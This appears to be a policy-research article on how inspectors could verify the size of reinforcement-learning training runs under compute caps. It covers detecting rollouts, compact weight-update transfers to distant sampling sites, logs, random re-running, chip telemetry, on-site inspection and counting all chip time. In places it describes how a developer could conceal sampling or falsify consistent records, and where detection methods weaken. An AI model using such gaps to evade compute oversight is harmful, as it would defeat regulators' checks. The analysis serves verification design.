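RL software also sends the model the same question many times. The studies described earlier used anywhere from a handful to 512 rollouts per question, while customers mostly ask different things. Repetition doesn't prove that a workload is RL, because evaluations repeat questions too. The pass@8 test in the RLAX experiment, for example, needs eight answers per problem. To detect repetition, inspectors would also have to read the requests, or at least have software compare them. *Beyond Training* points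 out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

Inspectors can more easily check whether a site has outside users, because a public service has customer accounts, bills and internet connections. But plenty of legitimate inference has no customer waiting for it, such as evaluations, overnight document processing and staff use of the company's own models. A lack of outside users is therefore a reason to ask what the site is running, but not proof that it is generating RL rollouts.

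Sending scored samples back to a trainer is the step that comes closest to the definition of RL, but it is hard to see from outside. A trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about nine hours. Companies also store their customers' conversations and sometimes train on them, so text leaving the building is weak evidence of RL. Inspectors would have to look at the software that receives the text.

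Traffic between groups of chips makes the trainer easier to identify than the samplers, because chips that perform updates together exchange large amounts of data at every step. Erben and colleagues suggest that a customer using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long time is a simple indicator of a large training run. Rollout chips don't need that network, so the indicator would miss them. It makes more sense for inspectors to find the trainer first and then trace which machines receive its weights and send it text.

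### How small a weight update can be

Tracing those connections would be easy if every new version of the weights were a huge file. A full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is about 62 gigabytes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites an RL run across distant sites in which sending this copy to the rollout workers took 14 minutes on average.

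Most of that transfer is unnecessary. Trainers usually keep parameters as 32-bit numbers, while rollout workers use 16-bit versions. An RL step changes most parameters so slightly that their rounded 16-bit values stay the same. The trainer can therefore send only the values that changed, along with their positions, and the workers can rebuild the new version exactly. In one example from the same paper, this cut the transfer from 14 gigabytes per worker to 140 megabytes, and the method also worked in a live run over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly hundredfold reduction with no loss of accuracy.

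Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other developers, has published figures for a much larger model. A full copy was 1,024 GiB, and the average difference between consecutive versions was 20.3 GiB, or about 2%. Sending mostly differences cut the total transfer over 50 steps by 94%, rather than 98%, because the trainer still sends a full copy from time to time. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the full copy would take about 2.4 hours and the average difference about three minutes.

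These figures come from a firm that sells the service, but they agree with the academic results and with what customers have done. Fireworks AI quotes Federico Cassano as writing that the RL run for Cursor's Composer 2 used three, and sometimes four, clusters around the world. Each cluster can download the updates from shared storage, without a direct connection to the trainer. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes other systems of this kind, including one that sends updates to rollout workers over long-distance networks.

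This means a sampling site can be far from the trainer and may receive only modest amounts of data. An inspector who visited only that site would see chips running a model and files arriving occasionally. To treat distant sites as one cluster, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, inspectors therefore need access to both the sampling site and the trainer.

### Checking a run that the developer has declared

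Verification is easier when the developer admits to the RL run and the dispute is about its size. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of check, and the table shows what each could establish about the parts of an RL run.

| Method | Sampling | Scoring | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of weights, samples and scores | Number of tokens generated, if the log includes unused ones | Which scorer ran and how many tokens it processed | Number of tokens trained on, and every version of the weights |
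| Re-running a random part | Whether the recorded model could have written the recorded answers | Whether the scorer gives the recorded scores | Whether the recorded answers turn one version into the next |
| Chip-use logs | Chip time, which looks like any other inference | Chip time of judge models, but not program checks on ordinary processors | Recognisable as training |
| On-site inspection | Where requests come from and where answers go | Which scorers are in use, including programs | Which chips make up the trainer |

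Small weight updates make a sampling site harder to spot, but they also let a lab keep records in less storage. By Fireworks AI's figures, 1,000 successive versions of a model would take up about 20 TiB if stored as differences between versions, compared with 1,000 TiB as full copies. The differences allow exact reconstruction, so an inspector could rebuild the model as it was at any step.

The developer writes these records, so inspectors have to compare them with something else. Erben and colleagues recommend estimating the compute in several ways, such as from the hardware, the model's size and its energy use, and treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The comparison catches careless underreporting, but not a false account whose figures agree.

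For RL, inspectors could compare the recorded tokens with the hours that the sampling chips ran. At a plausible 5% utilisation, the sampling in the earlier example would take about 1.1 million H100 hours. If the chips ran for 5 million hours, the recorded tokens would imply utilisation of only about 1.1%. A badly organised system might be that slow, but an inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

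Baker and colleagues describe repeating part of a declared workload to confirm that it took place. For an RL run, inspectors can load a recorded version of the model and run a forward pass over its recorded answers to see how probable those answers were under that version. RLAX already does this during training, and it is much faster than generating the answers again. Inspectors can also repeat an update and compare the resulting weights with the next recorded version, allowing for small rounding differences. Repeating program checks should give identical results, but repeating judge-model calls may not, because the verdicts vary randomly from one call to the next.

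A small random sample of steps is enough to expose widespread falsification. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and 5% of the records are false. Re-running 100 random steps takes 1% of the run's compute and has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one false record. Baker and colleagues add that re-running needs supporting rules to exclude fabricated records, and that cheap tests on every part of a training run may work better than thorough tests on a few.

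Most of the supporting rules apply to either training or inference, and RL needs both kinds. Inspectors can apply a gradient-similarity test to updates but not to sampling, while the rule about a declared training history is meant for inference.

The main gap is unused samples, because re-running can confirm that the recorded answers are real but not that they are the only ones. A cap that counts every generated token also covers unrecorded answers, so re-running has to be combined with a full record of the sampling chips' activity.

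**Chip-use logs.** Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU, using nine such measurements read once a second. The readings contain no weights or training data. Accuracy was lower for some deliberately disguised workloads.

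Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to energy use. Because of the backward pass, training on a token uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Sampling has no backward pass, so inspectors should be able to identify an RL run's updates from the logs, but its sampling should look like ordinary inference. The logs would still record how long each chip was busy.

The logs are useful only if nobody can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want counters that the operator cannot alter, signed transmission to the inspectors and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a full on-chip logging system was not yet available. The logs also rely on training and inference looking different, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their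 designs converge.

Inspectors on site can check which machines send weights to a group of chips, whether customers' requests reach those chips, and whether a proof checker or a set of unit tests runs beside them. A power meter cannot detect these connections. The draft by Scher and colleagues initially gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. It is encouraging for RL sampling that inspectors are more common, because inspection is the only one of the four methods that deals directly with where the answers go.

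Inspection is harder when a run crosses borders. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation to inspect them. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for workload data as proof of compliance. This data gives only an upper limit on a run's size, and it is less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, which may matter more for RL than for pre-training because an engineer knows whether a cluster's answers are used for training, even when its power use doesn't show this.

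### Counting all the chip time

If inspectors cannot separate sampling from other inference, they can count every hour that chips run at a site declared for RL as training. For this, they need only the number of chips, the hours and an assumed speed. They don't have to read any requests, which avoids the privacy problem.

The burden falls on ordinary services that share the site. Even with an exact count of operations, the popular product in the earlier example, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, would use up a cap of 10²³ FLOP in a day and a half. If chip time were counted at peak speed and the chips achieved 5% utilisation, the count would be 20 times too high, and the service would reach the cap in under two hours.

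A regulator could assume a lower speed, such as 20% of peak, the top of the main range that Denain and Wu use for RL. The service would then reach the cap in about nine hours. But some inference, especially reading long prompts, can exceed 20%, so this compute estimate would no longer be a guaranteed maximum.

Power meters might give a better maximum, since a chip generally draws more power when it performs more operations. According to Kimpson and colleagues in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), energy readings alone give only a weak limit on how much computation an operator can hide, but the limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work.

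For a whole company, the fallback of counting everything would include a great deal of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites reports that inference took 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 65% of the energy for Meta's language model in 2022. At those shares, total energy use would be 2.5 to 2.9 times that of training alone. Both companies' use of AI has changed a great deal since then.

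If a company ran its RL on declared chips at one site and served customers from chips at another, the fallback would apply only to the declared chips. But the company could no longer use idle chips from the other site for RL without having them counted. A large laboratory could manage this more easily than a small company with a single cluster.

A developer's RL work is harder to separate from other work on rented chips. Fireworks AI presents clusters in several regions to its customers as one pool. If an RL run used part of that pool, counting all the chip time at each site would add other customers' work to the developer's total. Inspectors would have to count only the developer's own jobs, using the billing and performance data that cloud providers already collect.

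A workable rule could make the fallback the default, counting all of a developer's chip time at the declared sites and at any site that received the trainer's weights. A developer who kept complete token logs, saved each version of the weights and allowed random re-running would have only its actual sampling counted. This is still milder than the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which hardware that inspectors cannot verify stays switched off under continuous checks, with a complete shutdown of the facility as the last resort.
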